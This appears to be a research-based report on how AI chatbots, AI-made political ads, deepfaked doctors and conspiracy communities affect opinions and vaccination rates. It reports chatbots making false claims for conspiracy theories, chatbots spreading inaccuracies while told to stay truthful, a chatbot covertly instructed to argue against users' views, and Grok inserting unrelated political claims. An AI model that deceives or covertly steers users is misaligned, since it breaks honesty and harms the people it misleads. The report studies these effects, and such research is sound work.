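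### Whether false claims persuade more than true ones

Someone willing to lie has more arguments to choose from, but listeners may notice that some of them are weak. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the usual instruction to use facts. This is weak evidence, because the instruction to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, however, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

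In the contest with debaters, conversations with more claims were also more persuasive, and it made little difference whether the claims were accurate. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that the other side had lied. David Rand, who worked on both the voter study and the 2025 British experiments, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

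Permission to lie can still help a chatbot defend a position that few facts support. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, about 23% of the checkable claims that GPT-4o made for a conspiracy theory were plainly false. Telling it to be truthful cut that share to 6% and made it much less persuasive. Someone arguing that measles is dangerous has plenty of true claims to use, but someone arguing that the vaccine causes autism would soon need false ones. A rule that limits chatbots to accurate claims therefore restricts anti-vaccine propaganda more than a health ministry's messages.

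A chatbot can also mislead people when nobody has asked it to. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though Lin and colleagues had told them to stay truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the study, called this an "uncomfortable implication" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025), because gaps in the models' knowledge can lead AI to spread uneven inaccuracies. A group that used a chatbot to campaign against a new vaccine might spread errors it did not intend.

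### How long the effect lasts

People who changed their opinion in these experiments usually moved much of the way back within weeks. Among British participants, 36–42% of the original effect remained a month after they talked with GPT-4o. Among American voters in the study by Lin and colleagues, about a third remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the commentary by Vargiu and Nai. The conversations against conspiracy theories were an exception, as their effect lasted.

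The longest follow-up comes from the contest with debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again 5–10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable.

A persuasive effect that fades can still be dangerous if it lasts until people have to act. A chatbot that turned parents against a vaccine in June could lead many of them to skip appointments the following weekend, even if it had little influence on their decision about a booster in December. Some of those parents would rebook later, but their children might catch measles in an outbreak before then.

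### Whether people act on it

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether persuasion also changes what people do, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot urged some of them to sign a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, which meant entering their name and email address on an outside website. In the first experiment, people who talked with the chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who discussed something neutral. In the second, which tried other persuasive strategies, the difference was 19.7 points.

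The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Packing a conversation with facts was one of the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. People who had not supported the cause changed their opinions most, but existing supporters were the most likely to act. It may therefore be easier for a chatbot to get a hesitant parent to act on their doubts than to create doubts in a confident parent.

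The AI also increased donations in the contest with canvassers, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When participants could donate again about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect.

Refusing a vaccine or hiding a sick relative has much greater consequences than signing a petition, which takes a minute, or giving away part of a small bonus, and a family may discuss it for days. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say that researchers still need to test AI persuasion on decisions such as vaccination.

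### Outside the laboratory

As sceptics object, researchers paid participants to listen in nearly all these experiments. Participants also often knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, which could have made them resist. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) report that conversations about health conspiracies had more effect when people thought they were talking to a human. Laboratory results could overstate the danger because participants were paid to listen, or understate it because they were on their guard.

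Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both possibilities at once. They built a chatbot that could search the web and handle everyday tasks, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly changed it for some participants so that it argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. A second group used the ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The rest also used the ordinary chatbot throughout, but had a neutral conversation at the end.

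Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval about zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points, compared with about one point for the hidden persuasion, which could be due to chance.

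One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the people it was trying to persuade had seen no mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% still never encountered the subject. They had paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and had chosen a topic that fits easily into talk about jobs and money, so a chatbot would probably have fewer chances to raise its topic in ordinary use.

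The hidden messages also had little effect on the people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimated it at 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The relevant sentences totaled about 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to mention basic income heard about it more often but were no more persuaded. The models could persuade people in open conversation, and in a separate paid experiment one such conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

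Users of the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that argued harder for its views would risk losing more customers. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the change soon became public.

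This is the best evidence for the sceptics' argument that getting attention is the main difficulty. But the study tested only one company-style chatbot with a cautious instruction, on one subject, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could train its model to be more persuasive instead of just changing its instructions. The result is also weak evidence about propaganda that reaches people in other ways, such as a fake doctor's video or a long exchange with somebody who seems to be another parent.

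Chatbots may also have more opportunities to persuade people about health than about politics. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. During an outbreak, many people would probably ask chatbots about the disease.

Another test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. Before the main experiment, they paid 2,922 of their users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign and half that of the open conversation. If a chatbot gave slanted answers to people who had asked about a vaccine, the effect might be this large. It might be smaller for people who already had a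 firm view.

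## AI-generated political advertising and health-conspiracy communities

Advertisers can pay to reach people, while a hidden chatbot has to wait for their attention. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates and political groups spent far more than ever before to show voters AI-made video. Health-conspiracy communities seldom need to buy attention because their members return by choice. The audiences for political advertising and health conspiracies can also merge, as they did when a president shared an AI-made video about a cure that one such community had awaited for years.

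### What campaigns bought in 2026

The most careful figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising. Its staff search for AI disclaimers, follow up news reports and watch for AI-made images, then confirm each case. Using estimates from AdImpact, a media-tracking firm, they found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 campaigns.

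Totals for 2026 spending on AI-generated political ads rose so fast that each is accurate only for its date. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave a first figure of at least $19.7 million in late May, and its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) followed in September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) gave the October figure. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter.

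| Date | AI-made advertisements | Spending | From Republican sponsors | With an AI disclaimer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | about $20 million | – | – | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 11 October | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 27% | Greenwood, Rogelberg |
| Published 12 November | – | $187 million | 90% | – | Deck |

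Some press figures that seem to conflict are the same count taken at different dates. On 6 October the project's directors still reported "almost 170" advertisements and $80 million, close to the September total, in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). The New York Times's $137 million, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), is the project's own October figure.

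Republican sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending by October. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept such advertisements because their leaders had been outspoken in support of AI. Democratic sponsors paid for 12% of the advertisements.

By late October, total spending on campaign advertising had passed $10 billion, according to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, so the $137 million was a little over 1% of it. The true share is higher, since nobody can spot every use of AI. The count includes advertisements in which AI supplied a stock shot of two people shaking hands, as well as those in which it fabricated a speech by an opponent. Because the staff find some advertisements through their disclaimers, they probably miss undisclosed ones more often, which would make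 the real rate of disclosure lower than 27%. Only 30 states require any disclaimer.

Campaigns also use AI in ways that viewers wouldn't notice and that advertising totals don't include. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican strategists who simulate voters' reactions to events and scan millions of social media sites for shifts in opinion. One operative also expected AI agents to call voters.

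### Few advertisements about vaccines

The best-known AI advertisement of the year attacked James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. His opponent, Ken Paxton, released a video in which a lifelike Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis and ends by drawing in a Bible with crayons. The script was based on Talarico's own statements, but the campaign altered some and took others out of context. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appeared after 20 seconds. Other Republican advertisements placed opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Small organisations also used AI, including a county party committee in Virginia that released three AI-made attacks on the state's governor (The Express Tribune, 2026).

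Few of these advertisements appear to have been about disease or vaccines. The Wesleyan Media Project published no breakdown of AI-made advertisements by subject, but the ones journalists described were mostly about religion, gender and unpopular allies. The closest to a health topic were AI-made videos by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity that mocked Talarico over gender transition, as PolitiFact reported. Across all congressional advertising, the cost of living and taxes came up most often, according to the release summaries in the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). Health care came up as a dispute about money. Michigan Public's *Ahead of midterms, Republicans run ads after cutting healthcare funds* (2026) describes candidates defending their changes to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

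Campaigns had good reason to avoid the subject of vaccines. The polling firm Fabrizio Ward surveyed 25 competitive districts and found that dropping recommended childhood vaccines appealed to one voter in five. Even among supporters of Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), the movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr., it appealed to only a third, according to the survey memo quoted in The Daily Signal. In another poll, cited by KFF Health News, three in four voters felt positively about the measles vaccine. At a campaign-style event in Pennsylvania in January 2026, Kennedy promoted new dietary guidelines and limits on food dyes, according to Axios' *MAHA's midterm election test* (2026).

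A candidate needs about half the votes, so it makes little sense to pay for a message that pleases a fifth of voters and irritates most of the rest. Someone selling an alternative to vaccination doesn't need a majority, and one voter in five is a market of tens of millions of people. Even a fraction of them skipping the measles vaccine is enough to open a gap in a town's protection. The shortage of vaccine advertisements in 2026 is therefore evidence about what wins elections, but poor evidence about what people with other aims will do with the same tools.

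### How much one advertisement changes

Political advertisements have small effects on average, which is the main reason not to treat $187 million as a measure of influence. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on advertising, canvassing and other contact with voters. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed opinions months before an election, but the change disappeared by election day.

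*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context...* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) describes 59 experiments that tested whether some political advertisements persuade more than others. About 34,000 Americans watched either advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign or a comparison video. Watching one advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in vote choice could be due to chance. Attack advertisements worked no better than positive ones, and it hardly mattered whether a candidate or an outside group had paid.

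*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that advertising had larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. An advertisement about a new vaccine might likewise change more minds than a presidential one. The YouTube trial of an advertisement in which Donald Trump recommended the COVID-19 vaccine supports this, if its uncertain estimate is right. Researchers have not run a matching trial of an anti-vaccine advertisement because it would put people at risk.

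*Political Deepfakes are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, tested an invented scandal about a senator on 5,750 Americans. Nearly half of the people who saw a deepfake of the scandal believed it had happened, and people who read about it or heard it as audio believed it about as often. *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber and colleagues, 2021) showed 278 Dutch people either a real clip or a deepfake of a politician making a tasteless joke. The deepfake lowered opinions of the politician but not of the party. Both experiments measured opinions immediately after a single viewing.

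Viewers who recognise a fake video may still keep the bad feeling it gave them, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker (2026) in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. If this is also true in health, a video of a child collapsing after an injection could unsettle a parent who knows the child does not exist. Disclaimers may not help much either, as the researcher quoted by The Express Tribune said of false political advertisements.

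Using AI can also hurt a campaign. In a poll that Greenwood reported, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, thought Paxton would have done better to let Talarico's quotations "speak for themselves". Neither the poll nor her opinion measures the effect on votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) mentions some evidence that AI may be counterproductive in campaigns, and cites a Marist survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

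An AI-made advertisement probably has about the same effect as the same advertisement made by a film crew. The risk may be greater among audiences who want its claim to be true.

### How health-conspiracy communities hold together

*The online competition between pro- and anti-vaccination views* (Johnson, Velásquez and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) is the best-known map of such a community. The researchers followed Facebook pages about vaccines, with tens of millions of followers, through the measles outbreaks of 2019. They built a network by linking each page to the pages it recommended, then sorted the pages by their position on vaccination.

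They found 317 pages opposed to vaccines, with 4.2 million followers, and 124 in favour, with 6.9 million. The remaining 885 pages, with 74.1 million followers, had taken no side. Many of these belonged to groups with another purpose, such as parents' associations. The opposing pages had fewer followers spread over more pages, with an average of about 13,000 each, compared with 56,000 for pages in favour.

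Anti-vaccine pages were also better connected. They had links throughout the network of undecided pages, while most of the large pro-vaccine pages sat at the edge and linked mainly to one another. A parents' group was therefore more likely to be linked directly to an anti-vaccine page than to a health agency's. Anti-vaccine pages also appealed to a wider range of interests, such as vaccine safety, alternative medicine and government secrecy, whereas pro-vaccine pages mostly repeated one message. During the outbreaks the anti-vaccine pages gained followers faster, and the researchers projected that opposition to vaccines could dominate the network within about ten years.

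That projection deserves caution because it extrapolates from growth over a few unusual months. Following a page is also a weak sign of belief, since journalists and worried doctors follow such pages too. Facebook also later changed the network by removing pages. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski et al., 2023) found that the company took down some anti-vaccine content, but overall engagement with such content did not fall. People who wanted to share it had other pages and groups to use, and a network with many small, well-connected parts is hard to break up by removing a few of them.

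That conclusion seems to clash with a popular claim that a handful of people produce most of the material. In *The Disinformation Dozen* (2021), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, attributed up to 65% of a sample of anti-vaccine posts on Facebook and Twitter to twelve people. They included Kennedy, who then led the anti-vaccine organisation Children's Health Defense, and Joseph Mercola, an osteopathic physician who sells supplements. The share included posts by other users that copied from the twelve or linked to them.

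Facebook rejected the claim. It objected that the analysis of its platform rested on 483 posts from 30 groups, some of them tiny, and said that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. That percentage does not show their share of anti-vaccine views, which also depends on how many views anti-vaccine posts received in total. If vaccine-related posts received a million views, the twelve would account for 500 of them. That would be half of the anti-vaccine views if there were 1,000, but only 2.5% if there were 20,000. The campaign group's sample may overstate the twelve's share, because it came from groups where they were likely to be popular.

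Facebook's own staff had found a similar concentration a few months earlier. According to an internal study that the Washington Post described in March 2021, 111 users contributed half of the vaccine-hesitant content in the part of the user base where it was most common. It seems that a small number of people, though perhaps far more than twelve, write or start much of the material, and that thousands of pages then spread it. If so, these communities already had plenty of content without AI.

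Money helps explain why those members keep going. The online store of Infowars, the outlet run by the American conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, took in about $165 million between September 2015 and the end of 2018, much of it from supplements, according to court records. In April 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration warned the company to stop presenting its silver products, including a toothpaste, as treatments for COVID-19. People who believe that hospitals are hiding the truth have a reason to buy a remedy from the person who claims to have exposed them, and having spent money on it gives them a further reason to believe the story.

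These communities now have closer links to political parties. Vaccine refusal once attracted Americans from both left and right. Kennedy came from a famous Democratic family, ran for president as an independent and endorsed Trump in 2024, and Trump then made him health secretary. Claims that used to circulate on small Facebook pages can now reach policymakers, and Republican strategists have reason to court the movement even if most voters dislike its views on vaccines.

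### The "medbed" video

AI-generated content can gain authority as it spreads through a health-conspiracy community. Someone generates an item, and members adopt it as proof of what they believe. A politician or large outlet then repeats it, and it returns to the community with that politician's or outlet's name attached. The process can stop at any step, and real cases rarely follow this order exactly.

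The "medbed" theory had circulated for years before an AI-made video about it became famous. Believers claim that governments have beds that can cure any disease, regrow limbs or reverse ageing, and that powerful people have kept them secret. In many versions, the technology comes from the military or aliens. The theory was popular among followers of QAnon, a conspiracy movement that cast Trump as the hero of a secret war against an evil elite. Many of them expected him to release the beds. Tesla BioHealing, an American firm unconnected to the car maker, was already selling products and overnight stays under the name "MedBed".

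On 27 September 2025, Trump posted a video on his platform, Truth Social, that looked like a Fox News segment. In it, an AI-made version of Lara Trump, who is his daughter-in-law and a Fox presenter, announced the first medbed hospitals. An AI-made Trump then promised every American a card giving access to them. Trump deleted the post the next day. Fox News said that it had never broadcast the segment. The White House press secretary later said that Trump had seen the video, posted it and taken it down, and that he had a right to do so.

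The community and its belief existed before the AI-generated video. It is unclear who made the video. AI added a realistic announcement of the event that believers were waiting for, with the faces and studio of a news channel they were likely to trust. Before AI, a skilled editor could have imitated the studio, but the voices and faces would have been harder to imitate, and few believers could have afforded to hire one.

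Trump's post gave the video a large audience and, while it stayed up, what looked like the president's endorsement. Major news outlets then explained the theory, many of them to readers who had never heard of it. Deleting the post did not clearly refute the theory. Sceptics could see this as correcting a mistake, while believers could decide that Trump had revealed the plan too early or that his enemies had forced him to withdraw it. The press secretary's explanation was consistent with both readings because it did not address whether the beds exist.

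The available evidence does not show how the post affected the community when it returned there. Estimating how much it strengthened the theory would require surveys of the same people shortly before and after the post. The possible harm is clearer. A cancer patient who expects a free and complete cure within months has a reason to postpone surgery, and in an epidemic the same promise could persuade someone that they do not need a vaccine.

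Politicians can also spread claims without AI. PolitiFact noted that Trump's repeated false claim about noncitizens voting appeared to pay off in the 2024 campaign. By that October, more than half of Americans were worried about noncitizens voting, according to a poll. The poll cannot separate the effect of repetition from existing worries, but it suggests that repeating a claim matters more than how it was made.

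AI can also move material in the opposite direction, from conspiracy communities into political advertising. In June 2023 a group working for Ron DeSantis, who was running against Trump for the Republican nomination, released a video that mixed real pictures of Trump with AI-made images of him hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci. Fortune (2023) reported that it had more than 8.3 million views within days. The images could only hurt Trump among people who already detested Fauci. The campaign used a hatred that others had spent three years building, and publicized it again.

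### Generated doctors who sell remedies

Supplement sellers have the most to gain from fake medical endorsements. Full Fact found deepfakes of academics on TikTok, and other deepfakes have shown doctors known from television. Fake videos showed Hilary Jones, a British general practitioner and broadcaster, promoting a cure for high blood pressure. In late 2024, Facebook advertisements used a deepfake of Jonathan Shaw, a diabetes specialist in Melbourne, to sell a supplement. The fake Shaw also disparaged metformin, the standard drug for type 2 diabetes.

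The Australian case is more worrying than an ordinary false cure because viewers could be harmed without buying the supplement. A patient who stopped taking metformin after watching would have uncontrolled blood sugar. The pitch also makes the supplement attractive by claiming that doctors prescribe a dangerous drug and suppress a natural one.

A seller can profit from an advertisement that persuades almost nobody. If 1,000 views cost $20 and each order brings in $40 of profit before advertising, one order per 2,000 views covers the cost. An experiment measuring the advertisement's average effect on viewers' opinions would find nothing, yet the seller could keep running it for as long as the platform allowed. If AI lets the seller test 50 invented doctors for the price of filming one real actor, only one of them has to do slightly better than the break-even rate.

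This business also reaches people whom conspiracy pages do not. Someone who searches for advice on diabetes may have no interest in conspiracy theories. The advertisement first offers a remedy and then someone to blame, and the seller can use a customer's email address to send more of both. Researchers have evidence of the advertisements and the sales model. They have much less on how many customers go on to join a lasting community, and most may only lose their money.

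During an outbreak, the same method could be applied to the disease in the news. Even if a fake paediatrician recommended vitamin drops for measles without mentioning vaccination, some parents would take the recommendation as a reason to delay vaccinating their children.

### AI as a character in the story

Conspiracy writers have also begun to include AI in their theories. In October, Health Impact News (2026), a website that also has sections on coconut and alternative medicine, asked in a headline whether someone was planning an AI "false flag", meaning an attack or emergency staged so that others take the blame. The article has no value as a source of fact, but it is an example of how such stories are constructed.

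The writer claims that officials plan to revive a bird flu pandemic, which the writer considers fake, and to frighten the public by pretending that AI can now design deadly viruses. The evidence is largely public statements by real people, whose warnings the writer treats as announcements of intent. Robert Redfield, who directed the CDC during Trump's first term, has predicted a bird flu pandemic. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, White House homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025, has written about AI and biological weapons and how the government should respond.

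In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held Event 201, an exercise in which officials and executives responded to a fictional coronavirus to expose weak points in planning. When a real coronavirus appeared, and before the COVID-19 pandemic had fully begun, conspiracy theorists presented the exercise as a rehearsal. Warnings about AI-designed pathogens can be misrepresented in the same way. Biosecurity researchers cannot avoid this by keeping quiet, because governments have to prepare for such risks in public.

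A story of this kind can influence readers before an epidemic begins. If bird flu began to spread between people next year, a reader who had accepted the article would already have an explanation for the first announcement, the first vaccine and any report that AI had played a part. Health officials would then have to argue against an account that seemed to have predicted their behaviour. How many people accept the article is a separate question.

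The story also complicates the hope that chatbots can change believers' minds, because someone who thinks AI is part of the deception has a reason to refuse the conversation. But this distrust is selective, since the medbed video was itself made with AI and appealed to much the same suspicion of official medicine.

### New believers or existing ones

Most of the evidence suggests that AI-made health conspiracy content mainly serves people who already want it. The medbed theory was years old when the video appeared, and the tracking studies from before the pandemic found that a tiny minority of Americans consumed most vaccine-sceptical content. Social media changed the supply of such material much more, by making conspiracy theories far easier to find, but it did not produce a general rise in belief. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (2022), Uscinski and colleagues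 compared surveys on dozens of theories in the United States, some going back to the 1960s, and on several more in Europe, and found no systematic increase.

That study is limited here because it ends before generative AI came into wide use, and because a stable average across many theories can hide a rise in one that matters for health. Belief can also become more consequential without becoming more common, as when a supporter of a movement becomes health secretary.

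AI could also reach people outside the existing communities. Advertisers can pay to reach sick people, politicians can post clips to followers who have never visited a conspiracy page, and chatbots can persuade the undecided, as GPT-4o did when it argued for conspiracy theories. Johnson's map suggests a fourth route, because so many undecided groups were already closely linked to opposing pages. Using AI to fill those pages with friendly, well-written posts might make them more attractive. AI swarms posing as parents could exploit the same links, but so far they are only a forecast.

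Small rates of recruitment can matter to a small community. Suppose a community has 10,000 members and a politician shows a clip to a million other people. If 5% of them watch it to the end and 1% of those are convinced, the community gains 500 members, or 5%. It would also lose members over the same period, and a clip that kept 500 people from leaving would have the same effect on its size.

Material that reaches only believers can therefore still do harm. It can keep them in the community, sell them things and, as the petition experiments suggest, get them to act on views they already hold. For example, a parent may have doubted the measles vaccine for years without getting round to applying for a school exemption. AI could supply the form, the wording and a reason to send it this week.

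## From changed opinions to vaccination rates and epidemics

A parent who comes to doubt the measles vaccine may still have the child vaccinated, because the school requires it or the appointment is already booked. Most persuasion experiments don't measure whether the child is vaccinated. Even when parents act on their doubts, the effect on an epidemic depends on how close the community already was to an outbreak.

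### Intentions after seeing false claims

The best-known experiment on health misinformation took place in September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available. For *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (2021), Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues showed five recent pieces of online misinformation to about 3,000 adults each in Britain and the United States, and accurate information to another 1,000 in each country. Compared with the accurate information, the misinformation cut the share of people who said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States.

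The 6 points include anyone who moved from "definitely" to leaning towards yes, and such people may well have had the vaccine when it arrived. The participants were judging a product that did not yet exist, so they had little other information about it.

In three experiments reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), seeing one piece of true or false information about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. Seeing five pieces in a row may have more effect than seeing one. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes from these and similar experiments that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small.

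### Multiplying persuasion by exposure

A small average effect can add up if enough people see the material. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimates the total effect during the first three months of the American COVID-19 vaccine rollout, from January to March 2021. It defines a post's impact as its effect on each person who sees it, multiplied by the number of people who see it.

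They first measured how 130 headlines of vaccine news stories changed people's intentions to get vaccinated, in experiments with 18,725 participants. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The researchers then used machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook, and weighted each prediction by the link's number of views.

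Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the total, according to *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so these links averaged roughly 0.04 views per user. Each viewing of a post containing false claims lowered the intention to vaccinate by about 1.5 points. The average loss was therefore about 0.05 points per user, which matches the researchers' estimate.

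Unflagged stories that implied vaccines were harmful lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as flagged stories did. Each viewing did less damage than viewing a flagged falsehood, but people saw the unflagged stories hundreds of millions of times. Many came from established news outlets. More than 50 million users saw a Chicago Tribune article headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which got over six times as many views as all the flagged links together. The death was real and the authorities were investigating it, so there was nothing false to flag, but the headline invited readers to assume that the vaccine was the cause.

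These totals are extrapolations that assume headlines affect people in a Facebook feed as they do in an experiment, and that the effects of separate viewings add up. Allen and colleagues also estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. That is well below the 5.3 million that results from counting every lost intention as a lost vaccination, but nobody observed the vaccinations themselves.

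The same multiplication applies to AI. Flagged falsehoods would have needed about 400 million views to do as much harm as the misleading stories, so even a large number of AI-made posts would have little effect if few people saw them. Conversations with chatbots have larger effects, often around 10 points immediately afterwards. If one person in 200 had such a conversation with a chatbot arguing against a vaccine, the average loss would be 0.05 points, the same as from all the flagged links. Nearly one person in four would need to have such a conversation to match the 2.28 points.

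### True figures, false conclusions

Loomba and colleagues found that scientific-sounding misinformation was more strongly associated with declines in people's intention to get vaccinated. Two examples from 2026 started from real health records.

*Researchers recommend how to tackle vaccine misinformation* (Cornmell, 2026) describes an unpublished analysis of 18,468 American children that linked vaccination to chronic illness. The analysis appeared on a US Senate committee's website as a hearing submission, then in a documentary, and anti-vaccine influencers cited it widely. The vaccinated children had about seven recorded healthcare visits a year and the unvaccinated children about two, so doctors had far more chances to notice and record an illness in the vaccinated group. The records also covered a median of 970 days for vaccinated children, compared with 461 for the others. Asthma and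 similar conditions often appear later in childhood, so the longer records would have included more cases even if the vaccines had no effect.

In November, a Substack article claimed that measles vaccines were "linked to" 1,700% more deaths than measles infection since 1995. The claim spread on X, Facebook and Instagram as the United States lost its measles elimination status. CEDMO's *Measles threat downplayed in posts misrepresenting vaccine safety* (2026), a republished fact-check by the news agency AFP, explains that the writer had misread data submitted to a government vaccine safety database. A report to such a database records that a death followed a vaccination but does not establish the cause. The comparison is also skewed because vaccination had made measles rare for most of those years, so few people could have died of it.

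A chatbot told to use only accurate numbers could still write articles like these.

### From intentions to vaccinations

Evidence on actual vaccination is scarcer than evidence on intentions. *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, a systematic review, found 29 studies that linked misinformation to hesitancy or negative views of vaccines, but only four that linked it to lower uptake. Such links are hard to interpret because a county where people share many anti-vaccine posts probably also has many residents who would have refused the vaccine anyway.

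*Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) goes further than a simple correlation. The study located anti-vaccine tweets by county, estimated how much of this content people in each county had seen, and combined the estimates with local records of cases and vaccinations. It then fitted an epidemic model in which people who see the content become hesitant at some rate, and found that exposure helped to explain why some counties vaccinated fewer people. This method is closer to real events than a survey experiment, but the result still depends on whether the model accounts for other differences between counties, such as politics.

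An older case shows that false claims can cause harm years later. In the late 1990s a newspaper in Swansea campaigned over parents' fears about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and vaccination fell further in its area than in the rest of Wales. *Asymptotic behavior for a general class of spreading models* (2025) attributes the large measles outbreak in South Wales in 2012–2013 to rumours that had lowered vaccination. Many children who missed their doses were teenagers by then, so counting cases only in the year after the campaign would have missed most of the harm.

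Timing also affects how much a short-lived change of opinion matters. American children are due two doses of measles vaccine in their first six years, so in any month only about one child in 36 has a dose due. Suppose a campaign made every parent of a young child 5 percentage points less likely to vaccinate for one month. About 14 in every 10,000 young children would miss a dose, and some would catch up later. In early 2021, however, the whole country was deciding within a few months whether to take a new COVID-19 vaccine, so even a brief loss of confidence could affect a large part of the population.

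Some parents who never vaccinate their children have not decided against it. About 280,000 American kindergartners lacked proof of a complete MMR series in the 2025–2026 school year, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated 2026), but only about 155,000 had an exemption from one or more vaccines. At least 125,000 therefore had neither. Some may have missed appointments, and others may have had the vaccine but lost the record.

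Formal refusal is growing, though. The share of kindergartners with an exemption rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in one year. According to Georgetown CCF's *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026), medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–2020, so religious and personal exemptions account for the growth. School records show what parents did rather than how they answered a survey, but they do not show what the parents had read.

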